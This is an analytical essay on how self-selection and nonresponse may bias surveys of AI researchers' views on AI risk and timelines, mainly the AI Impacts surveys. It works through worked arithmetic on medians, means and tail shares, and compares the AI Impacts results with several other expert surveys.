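| Mean | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| Median | 5% | 1% |
| Share saying 60% | 10% | 18% |
| Share saying 20% or more | 30% | 27% |
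| Share saying 5% or more | 70% | 45% |

A newspaper would make researchers seem more worried than they are if it reported the mean of these answers, and less worried than they are if it reported the median.

In the full group, 300 people answer below 5% and 300 answer above it, so the median is 5%. But among the most extreme answers, low ones outnumber high ones by three to one. Once most of the people with middling answers drop out, those who answer 1% make up more than half of the remaining group, so the median falls to 1%.

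The mean rises even though the median falls. The few people who say 60% are almost 48 points above the true mean, while those who say 1% are only about 11 points below it. The two end groups average 15.75% and the two middle groups average 10%, so the mean rises when fewer people from the middle take part. If the most worried group said 30% instead of 60%, the end groups would average only 8.25%. Uneven participation would then lower the mean from 9.3% to 8.7%, and the median would still drop from 5% to 1%.

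The effect on the tail share depends on where the tail begins. The share saying 60% nearly doubles, but the share saying at least 20% falls slightly, because that wider tail includes people with middling estimates, who are underrepresented. The choice of threshold would therefore change a reader's impression of how widespread concern is.

### If the worried were three times as likely to answer

Most criticism of the AI Impacts survey concerns selection in one direction, with worried researchers replying more than unworried ones. A tail share makes this easy to calculate. If people in the tail are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, then

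odds among respondents = *k* × odds in the population

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked through a case of this kind in January 2024, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's (2024) summary of the 2023 survey. Roughly 40% of respondents had given at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Christiano asked what would follow if researchers concerned about risk had been three times as likely to respond.

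The observed odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives 0.22, a share of about 18%, which Christiano rounded to 20%. The survey's overall response rate of 15% doesn't rule this out. At that rate, a true share of 18% would mean that about 33% of the concerned researchers replied, compared with 11% of the rest.

The same calculation works for smaller imbalances. The last column below converts each one into Meng's correlation, assuming a 15% response rate.

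| How many times as likely the concerned were to reply | True share behind an observed 40% | Correlation between concern and replying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.24 |

The median is less sensitive to uneven participation, but it can still move. On the survey's five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%, and 42% gave them less than 5%. Suppose people in the first group were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. To correct for this, each answer below 10% would have to count double. The population's median would then be at about the 41st percentile of the recorded answers, which is just below 5%. If the first group were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the median would be at about the 44th percentile and would still be 5%.

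### The dispute over the threefold figure

Christiano was answering a commenter called lilly, who doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could show what AI researchers in general think. Lilly thought many researchers weren't very concerned about AI risk, might not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered it differently. Lilly also thought 15% was low for a survey that paid its participants so well.

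Christiano agreed that a drop from 40% to 20% would be a significant revision, but found a threefold effect "implausibly large" and a twofold one surprising. The invitation had described the survey as being about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to so strongly influence who replied. The usual size of correlations in other fields also made him doubt such a large effect. If one opinion could double people's chance of answering, many other opinions and traits presumably could too. But a single outcome can't have many large, independent influences, a constraint statisticians discuss as the piranha problem.

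He noted that response rates differed by at most about 1.5-fold between demographic groups, such as academic and industry researchers. If views on risk affected response rates by as much, in either direction, the true share would be between about 30% and 50%. He also argued that paying participants should reduce the influence of their opinions on whether they respond.

Lilly replied that the vague invitation had been the right decision but couldn't rule out bias at such a low response rate. Respondents were probably younger, less well paid and more likely to know the earlier surveys. Lilly added that several leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors as evidence on whether researchers were really unconcerned. Grace had already asked why an impression from such conversations should be less biased than the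 survey.

Neither Lilly nor Christiano had measured the effect of opinions on participation, and Christiano said he knew of no research that would help estimate it. Lilly was right that the survey couldn't exclude a large bias. But the journals' thresholds are weak evidence that there was one, because response rates and bias were only weakly correlated in Groves and Peytcheva's 59 studies. Christiano's estimate of 1.5 is a reasonable starting point, though it rests on an analogy. Organisers can look up where nonrespondents work and how senior they are, but not what they think about AI risk, and opinions might affect participation more or less than job titles do.

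Lilly had suggested inviting a smaller random sample and paying each participant much more, perhaps $100, and Christiano agreed that this would be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey, checks the median by looking at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they are worried about it, so this is good evidence that committed worriers didn't produce the 5% median. It is much weaker evidence about the 40%, since a tail share can change substantially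 without moving the median. It also doesn't rule out bias from the absence of people who ignored the invitation because they thought the whole subject was silly.

Large imbalances are easier to believe when participants come from a particular community. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a forecasting survey whose participants were mostly early-career AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. If 38% of the field holds such a view, those people would have to be about five times as likely as others to take part to produce that result. Some of the gap may reflect changes of opinion since 2023, but an email sent to every author at six venues should be far less selective than a survey that circulates among people already interested in the topic.

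### Arrival dates

Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have a long tail of late, reassuring dates, because nobody can expect it earlier than today but they can expect it in three centuries, or never. If the groups of 300, 400, 200 and 100 researchers said 5, 20, 50 and 300 years and replied at the same rates as before, the median would fall from 20 years to 5, while the mean would rise from about 50 years to 65. The low response from the middle groups would therefore make HLMI seem closer or further away depending on whether the median or the mean was reported.

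Grace and colleagues entered answers of "never" as 100 million years. One such answer among 1,000 respondents would add 100,000 years to the mean date. Leaving these answers out also distorts the mean, because it has the same effect as if those people had refused to answer.

Averaging the respondents' probability curves, as the survey did to get its published dates, avoids this problem. Someone who says "never" contributes a probability of roughly zero for every year, so the exact number entered for them hardly matters. The average for any year is an ordinary mean of probabilities, so the covariance formula applies directly.

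A bias in those probabilities shifts the published date further when the probabilities rise slowly. Suppose one researcher in ten would say "never" and none of these researchers reply, while everyone else replies at the same rate. When the respondents' average reaches 50%, the true average is only 45%. In the 2023 results, the chance of HLMI rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about 2 points a year. At that pace, the true average would reach 50% about two and a half years later than the respondents' average. The chance that all occupations would be fully automatable rose much more slowly, from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, so the same 5-point gap would mean a delay of about ten years. Both delays would be longer if the probabilities rose more slowly after reaching 50%.

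## Who answers the large surveys of AI researchers, and does it change the results?

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, and in 2023 its team also looked up facts about people who hadn't replied. This makes its surveys useful for checking whether selective participation has distorted a published figure. The checks rule out some large errors in the 2023 results, but they provide much less information about the four in five invited researchers who never opened the questionnaire.

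### Four rounds of one survey

The first round, in 2016, went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the survey with authors from the same two conferences, and the 2023 round added four more venues.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Median for "extremely bad" outcomes |
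|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 2025 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 5% |

The median risk stayed at 5% in all of these rounds, while the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the last two. The wider invitation list didn't cause that shift. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who hadn't, and the two groups' 50% dates were only about three months apart.

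Each survey round draws a new group of volunteers, so a change in who replies can look like a change of opinion. Sarma and colleagues mention an alternative, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same experts answer questions repeatedly so that researchers can track how each expert's views change.

The apparent fall in pessimism between 2022 and 2023 may partly reflect who finished the survey. The mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to quit in 2022, the remaining answers would have overstated respondents' concern.

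But dropout would have to be extremely selective to explain the whole difference. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question. If the true share among all 738 was 38%, only about 7% of the 179 who didn't answer held the more worried view. Dropout should also have inflated the 2022 answers to the two extinction questions that appeared in both rounds, but the average answers barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on one and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other.

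AI Impacts' newest release, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers the 2024 round. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents. The response rate seems to have dropped sharply. AI Impacts refers to tens of thousands of people who didn't take part in the 2024 round. If it invited at least 20,000 people, no more than about 8% replied, roughly half the 2023 rate. A difference between the 2023 and 2024 results is therefore harder to interpret than one between 2022 and 2023.

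### How the 2023 round found its respondents

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and found email addresses for 20,066. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced, which left 18,459. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, but it included links to earlier rounds and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients could find out more. The team announced the survey in advance, invited most people on 15 October and sent them four reminders before closing it on 24 October.

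Of the people with working addresses, 3,270 opened the questionnaire and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. This isn't unusually low for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offered participants $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to complete a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. In a pilot, the team randomly chose 1,003 people to be offered payment and another 1,003 to be offered none. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group.

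Grace's earlier trial of offering $100 seems to contradict this, since it "if anything" lowered the response rate. The randomised pilot deserves more weight, because Grace has described her 2022 experiments with the invitation as informal. She sent small batches and changed several features at once. If she tested $100 in the same way, another change could have hidden its effect. Both results could also be right if $50 attracts people but $100 from a stranger looks like a scam.

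Reminders had a clearer effect. In 2022, response rates were 8–9% before the repeated reminders and about 17% after them.

A higher response rate is useful mainly if it brings in people with different views. In principle, the pilot could test this by comparing the paid and unpaid groups' answers. But even with 150 respondents in each group, an 11-point difference in the share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% probability would barely have been distinguishable from chance. A useful test would need several thousand people in each group.

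### Which researchers were missing

To compare researchers who replied with those who didn't, Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They looked up each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and sector (industry or academia), making a best guess from public information.

Four groups were less likely to reply than the average person invited. Researchers in industry were about 65% as likely, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, women about 70%, and people in Asia 84%. The figures for industry researchers and women are converted from published comparisons of respondents with nonrespondents, using the overall response rate of 15%. In those comparisons, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common.

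| Group | Likelihood of replying, relative to the average person invited | How the group's answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | about 65% | Same median extinction risk as academics, 5% |
| Women | about 70% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%, against 58% of all respondents |
| Asia (answers are for people who took their first degree there) | 84% | HLMI 11 years earlier than others, and a median extinction risk of 10% |

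These imbalances matter only where the missing group would answer differently, and the clearest case is researchers who studied in Asia. About 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and gave their region had studied there as undergraduates. If they were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, their true share would be about 46%. Giving them that weight would bring the 50% date for HLMI forward by less than a year and slightly raise the estimates of extinction risk. This bias therefore makes the survey slightly too reassuring, although critics usually suspect it of being too alarming.

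Women made up around a tenth of each sample, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the overall figures much. If women's average estimate were 5 points lower than men's, restoring women to their full share would lower the overall average by about 0.2 points.

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on views about extremely bad outcomes. The results by citation count support this, since 56% of respondents with at least 10,000 citations gave such outcomes a probability of 5% or more. The results by time in the field support it less well. The share was 54% among respondents with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty, so the median in the last group was below 5%. If people with more years in the field were less likely to reply, the survey would slightly overstate the field's concern.

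Comparing respondents with the field on employer, gender and region cannot detect selection within those groups. If worried researchers reply more often than unworried ones in both academia and industry, the respondents could match the field on all three traits and still be more worried than the field as a whole.

### Grace's defence, point by point

In October 2025, Grace published an FAQ defending the survey's methods. Her main claim is that disproportionate participation by people worried about AI risk didn't produce the 5% median. Several of her arguments, which vary in strength, also apply to selective participation more broadly.

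About 95% of the people who answered any question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts argues that this also makes it unlikely that many people declined to take part because they expected such questions, since people with that objection should also have quit when they reached them. This second inference is weaker, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and is about to earn $50 may tolerate a question that would have put them off at the start.

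The 492 people who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing are a more informative group. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. In the extreme case where all of them would have put the risk at zero, the share of people giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to 32%, and the median would fall to just below 5%. Most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to their views on AI risk, so the real effect should be much smaller. The other 15,189 people with working addresses never opened the questionnaire.

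Grace also argues that recipients had little idea what the survey would ask. In 2022 she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation and saw no systematic effect on response. The 2016 round, when far fewer people had heard of the organisers, also produced a median of 5%. The journal article is more cautious than the FAQ. In it, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to know of the survey, because earlier rounds had been widely publicised and many researchers had taken part before.

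Third, few respondents had a special interest in the subject. Only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 7.6% had thought as much about when such machines would arrive. Grace treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety. A group that small could have shifted the results only so far. If all of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them would cut the share of respondents who did so from 38% to 31% and leave the median at 5%. These figures don't show whether enthusiasts replied at a normal rate, because nobody knows how common they are in the field.

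Removing the people with a special interest could lower the mean more than the median. The mean answer to the main extinction question was 16.2%. If those people averaged 40%, which is a guess, the rest would average about 13.5%.

Her best evidence is still the median answer of 5% among people who had given the subject little thought. On the same extinction questions, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

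The relationship between thought and pessimism is less clear on the five-outcome question, because two tables in the journal article conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In the other, the median was 5% both for people who had thought more and for people who had thought less. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must be above 10% too.

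The 71% figure is the more doubtful of the two. If it were correct, the first table's two groups would together contain about 1,000 people who answered above 10%. Only about 1,030 of the 2,704 respondents to this question answered 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 who had thought a moderate amount could have given a high answer. The conflict should be easy to resolve, since the responses are public and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces open-source code for analysing them.

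Grace also considers people who refuse because of their opinions. In 2024, the team gave nonrespondents a link for explaining why they didn't want to take part, and 12 used it. Two cited consequences they expected from such research. The published summary lists the complaints that it would help campaigns to slow AI down and that it would draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", without identifying who made each one. From this tiny sample, Grace suggests that about 10% of nonrespondents might refuse for such reasons, though she doubts the true figure is that high.

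She adds that even 10% would make little difference, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a tenth of the nonrespondents would have put the risk at zero, and the rest resemble the respondents. The share of the field giving at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes would fall from 38% to 35%. The mean on the main extinction question would fall from 16.2% to about 14.8%, and the median would still be 5%.

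### How sturdy is the 5% median?

Grace's evidence shows that a small group of enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. A slight tendency across the whole field for researchers who see more risk to respond could more easily have raised it. On the five-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability below 5%. If 52% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%.

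For the typical researcher to put the risk below 5%, people who put it at 5% or more would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to reply as people who put it lower. The survey measured a larger imbalance than this between industry researchers and everyone else. Correcting for such a difference might lower the median only to 3% or 4%, which would hardly change the practical conclusion.

The respondents who had thought little about the subject provide some reassurance, but they were still willing to answer a survey about the future of AI. Researchers who ignored the email may have been less interested in the future of AI or just busy, and there is no way to tell which from the respondents' answers.

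The uncertainty is wider for means and for tail shares, such as the proportion of researchers who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The checks on dropout and special interest don't rule out an imbalance smaller than the threefold one Christiano rejected but still substantial. Grace's defence is mostly about the median, so it gives less support to headlines about that proportion.

### What the critics get right

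Scientific American's article criticising the headlines about the survey also reported that Margaret Mitchell, a prominent AI ethics researcher, hadn't replied. Her absence shows that nonrespondents include people with developed opinions about AI's harms, as well as people who never saw the email, but one case can't show in which direction the results are wrong.

Some sceptics may have good reason to refuse, because respondents to the five-outcome question must assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and a researcher who rejects that premise may see no sensible way to answer. The result is also conditional on this assumption, so it isn't an estimate of the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. But the separate extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their means were higher, at 14.4% to 19.4%, so it can't explain why respondents appeared worried.

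Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts might shape the survey to suit its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because it has found funding for this work easily, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce nonresponse bias. The source of the funding is a fair reason to inspect the questions, but it affects who replies only if the people invited to take the survey know about it and care.

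The respondents' other answers also make it unlikely that campaigners dominated the sample. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, more than half chose "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, only 5% of respondents chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster". 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. People who took part mainly because they feared AI would be unlikely to give these answers, although the sample could still contain a moderate excess of worried people.

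### A survey that asked for one greatest worry

In a survey led by O'Donovan at University College London, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their single greatest worry about AI, whereas 38% of the AI Impacts respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that either survey reached the wrong people. A researcher could give such outcomes a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

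Much of the gap between the two surveys comes from what they asked. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass misinformation might well name misinformation as the greater worry. One survey could then count that researcher as concerned about extinction while the other did not, and both would be accurate. Even if everyone in a field thought extinction was a serious risk, the share naming it as their greatest worry could be tiny.

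The AI Impacts sample gave a similar ordering when asked a more similar question. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme" concern, behind false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control, inequality, dangerous groups and bias. The sample therefore put several nearer problems ahead of this scenario, while giving a median extinction risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

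The two samples may also differ, but comparing the surveys' headline figures can't show by how much. The University College London survey had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than the AI Impacts survey, but a response rate of only about 4%. According to AI Impacts, its other weaknesses include that O'Donovan and colleagues chose whom to invite without a transparent rule and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in this comparison, and a lower response rate doesn't by itself make the other survey more biased. An organiser would have to ask both groups identical questions to isolate the sample's effect, and randomly assign the two questions within one group to isolate the question's effect.

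In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. About 20% replied, and their median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. The median was 5% in both AI Impacts surveys, so a temporary change of opinion in 2019 seems unlikely. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the question was similar but not identical, and the 2019 survey also changed the definition of HLMI. These changes or a difference in who replied could explain the three-point gap.

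In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the population the survey was meant to represent. The 36% figure is close to the 38% from AI Impacts, but agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible isn't the same as giving it a 10% chance. The match is therefore little evidence that either sample was representative.

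### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Outcomes are now known for some of the 2023 respondents' shorter-range forecasts. Comparing the two can show how large the respondents' errors were and whether selective participation could plausibly have caused them, but not whether the respondents represented their field.

Grace and colleagues reported that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers.

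The proof may not meet the survey's exact condition, which gives the system a list of famous unsolved problems and requires it to "solve one without more input from humans". A proof that relied on mathematicians' guidance wouldn't count. But the survey counted a task as feasible even before anyone had done it, as long as one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Even if a fully independent solution took until 2030, the survey's 50% date would be about 20 years too late.

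Each respondent's forecast was spread over many years, so someone whose 50% date is 2050 can still give an earlier solution some chance. A single surprise is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than the 24-year gap suggests.

Respondents were cautious about machine-learning research as well as mathematics. They gave AI even odds of routinely producing theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of writing a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference within 19. By July 2024, less than a year after the survey, a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That contest is much easier than research, but the result showed how quickly AI's mathematical ability was improving.

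About 250 people gave forecasts for each task, so chance would add some error, but selective participation would have to be extreme to produce a gap this large. For example, if respondents gave the mathematics milestone an average probability of 10% of being feasible by the end of 2026, nonrespondents would have needed to average 57% for the average across everyone invited to be 50%. Two groups of researchers might disagree that much, but it's hard to see why nearly everyone who was optimistic about mathematics would have ignored the invitation.

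The differences between groups that Grace and colleagues could measure were too small to change the overall results much. Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four newer venues differed by less than a month in their forecasts of when AI would prove publishable theorems. The largest regional difference was in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which people who had studied in Asia expected 11 years earlier than everyone else. If the whole field had answered like the Asian group, the HLMI date would have been only about seven years earlier.

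Wording is a stronger candidate, since changing the question format alone doubled the estimated time to a 50% chance of HLMI. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Respondents expected a famous mathematics problem to be solved three years after machines could do every task better than human workers. Both forecasts could be right, because machines might surpass every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that no mathematician had solved. But the gap suggests that people answered each question by intuition instead of deriving the dates from a single view of progress.

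Most of the error probably comes from a misjudgement that respondents shared with many people who didn't reply. Todd's comparison of forecasts with later events also suggests this, since superforecasters, who were selected differently, underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts did.

The errors don't all run in one direction. In 2016, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it didn't arrive, as they thought most likely. When researchers answered again in 2022 and 2023, they predicted later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 round. In the 2023 round, researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the coding systems of 2026 have given no reason to think that date was too early.

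## How do answers differ when respondents know the subject in advance?

AI Impacts invited researchers from across the field without mentioning risk. Other organisers have surveyed people who already worked on AI risk or had come to hear a talk about it. Where the questions are at all similar, these people give much higher estimates of the risk. This could be because worried people are more likely to take part, but studying the subject could also have made them worried, and differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

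### Four surveys with four different questions

The highest estimates come from the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote about the danger of advanced AI. The organisers publicised the event mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

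In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, sent a survey to about 117 specialists, most of them at organisations that researched long-term AI risk, including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a broader survey. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with some PhD students and the AI safety researchers on a fellowship in Cambridge.

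In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited their 272 specialists through direct invitations, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
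|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, before the event | 89 | about half of those present | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Mean 50.5%, median in the 40–60% band |
| Bensinger | 44 | about 38% | Chance that the future is drastically less valuable than it could have been, because of (a) too little technical safety research or (b) AI not doing what its deployers intended | Means about 30% and 40%, medians 20% and 30% |
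| Field | 111 | 10% | Agreement with nine statements | 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 20% of 826 tracked invitations | Chance of a catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

Only the Harvard question closely resembles one from AI Impacts, whose respondents gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Even here, the added assumption that companies proceed unimpeded probably raised the answers, because it rules out intervention by regulators.

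Bensinger's questions cover much more than extinction. One respondent pointed out that they could include a future far better than the present, but one that might have been drastically better still. The Delphi study counted more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so the highest figure, 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

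Field didn't ask for probabilities, and the results give different impressions depending on which statement a reader picks. Although 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

### Selection before anyone replied

People can select themselves into a survey both when they join the group the organiser approaches and when they decide whether to answer. Simple arithmetic suggests that joining the group mattered more in the Harvard and Bensinger surveys.

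If everyone at the Harvard talk outside the matched 89 had put the risk at zero, the mean for the whole audience would still have been 25%, well above the AI Impacts figure. In Bensinger's survey, the 73 or so people who didn't reply would have needed to average about 8% on the first question and 2% on the second to bring the whole group's mean down to 16.2%. Averages that low are hard to believe for people whose employers worked on the problem.

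Apart from differences in wording, most of the gap arose when people chose a career or decided how to spend an evening. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much more likely a worried researcher is to answer an email sent to a whole field.

The Delphi study mixes the two kinds of selection. Saeri and colleagues could track responses only for direct invitations and nominations, which produced 163 completed surveys, so up to 109 of the 272 experts (40%) came through professional networks or the public form. The researchers warn that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than others. If the study's public data record how each expert was recruited, comparing volunteers with invited experts could test this.

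The Delphi experts also chose which risks to rate, giving probabilities only for those on which they claimed expertise. Thirty-four claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the lack of transparency of AI systems. People may specialise in a risk because they think it is serious, which would raise the estimates for every risk.

Field's sample shows that a few enthusiasts can have little effect on a broader group's average. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and strongly rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a 1-to-5 agreement scale. The average for all respondents was 3.13, and it would have been about 3.3 without the safety researchers.

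In Bensinger's survey, respondents who gave high probabilities wrote many more substantive optional comments than the others did, which hints that worry affects effort even among specialists. Strong concern may have made them willing to spend longer on the survey, or they may have felt that a high number needed more explanation.

### Which came first, the worry or the knowledge?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, faced the same puzzle in a survey about computers capable of subjective experience. Most of their 67 participants had some connection to communities that take this possibility seriously, such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. People who are already convinced may seek out such communities. Members may also reinforce one another's opinions, or become more convinced because they encounter good arguments.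 Caviola and Saad say their data can't distinguish these explanations.

A sample of specialists would not represent all AI researchers, whatever the reason for the specialists' greater concern. The reason matters to a reader deciding whose estimate to trust. If good arguments made the specialists worried, their views may be a better guide to the risk than those of the wider field, but if worried people became specialists, their greater concern adds no evidence about the risk.

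People who know more about the subject tend to be more concerned, as in the AI Impacts answers about extinction. Field tested whether respondents knew terms from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew this term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

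Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But scepticism could equally explain the unfamiliarity, since someone who considers the risk negligible has little reason to learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample could also have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and concern, because they were both more familiar with the terms and more concerned.

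At Harvard, by contrast, people who had read a lot about AI risk arrived with about the same estimates as newcomers. Selection can hide a relationship that exists in the wider population, so this similarity doesn't establish that knowledge had no effect or that only worry led people to attend.

Suppose 60% of 500 well-read people are worried about AI risk, but only 20% of 500 newcomers are. Well-read people have professional reasons to attend an event on the subject, so 20% of the worried ones come and 10% of the others. Newcomers rarely come unless they are worried, so 12% of the worried ones come and 1% of the others. The audience then contains 80 well-read people, of whom 60 are worried, and 16 newcomers, of whom 12 are worried. Three-quarters of each group in the audience are worried, even though well-read people in the population are three times as likely to be worried as newcomers.

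The Harvard event also offers some direct evidence that arguments can raise estimates. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

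There was no comparison group, though, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree. Those who came may also have been unusually open to persuasion. Even if the talk caused the full 6-point rise, that is much smaller than the 34-point gap between this audience and the AI Impacts respondents, although years of reading might have a larger effect than one evening.

Field ran a better-controlled test by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each text also took under five minutes to read, so the experiment is weak evidence about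 the effect of studying a field.

### What guesses about colleagues reveal

Caviola and Saad asked participants two questions that, together, could expose a self-selected sample. They first asked how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computers with subjective experience, would exist by 2040. They then asked participants to guess the median answer of the other experts in their own group. Participants could earn more money for accurate guesses, which gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

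| Group | People | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

People's guesses presumably draw on all the colleagues they have met or read, while the survey's median includes only those who took part. If AI experts know their field well and its true median is about 32%, a survey result of 50% suggests that people who expect digital minds soon were more likely to respond. The 18-point gap would then be a rough estimate of the bias.

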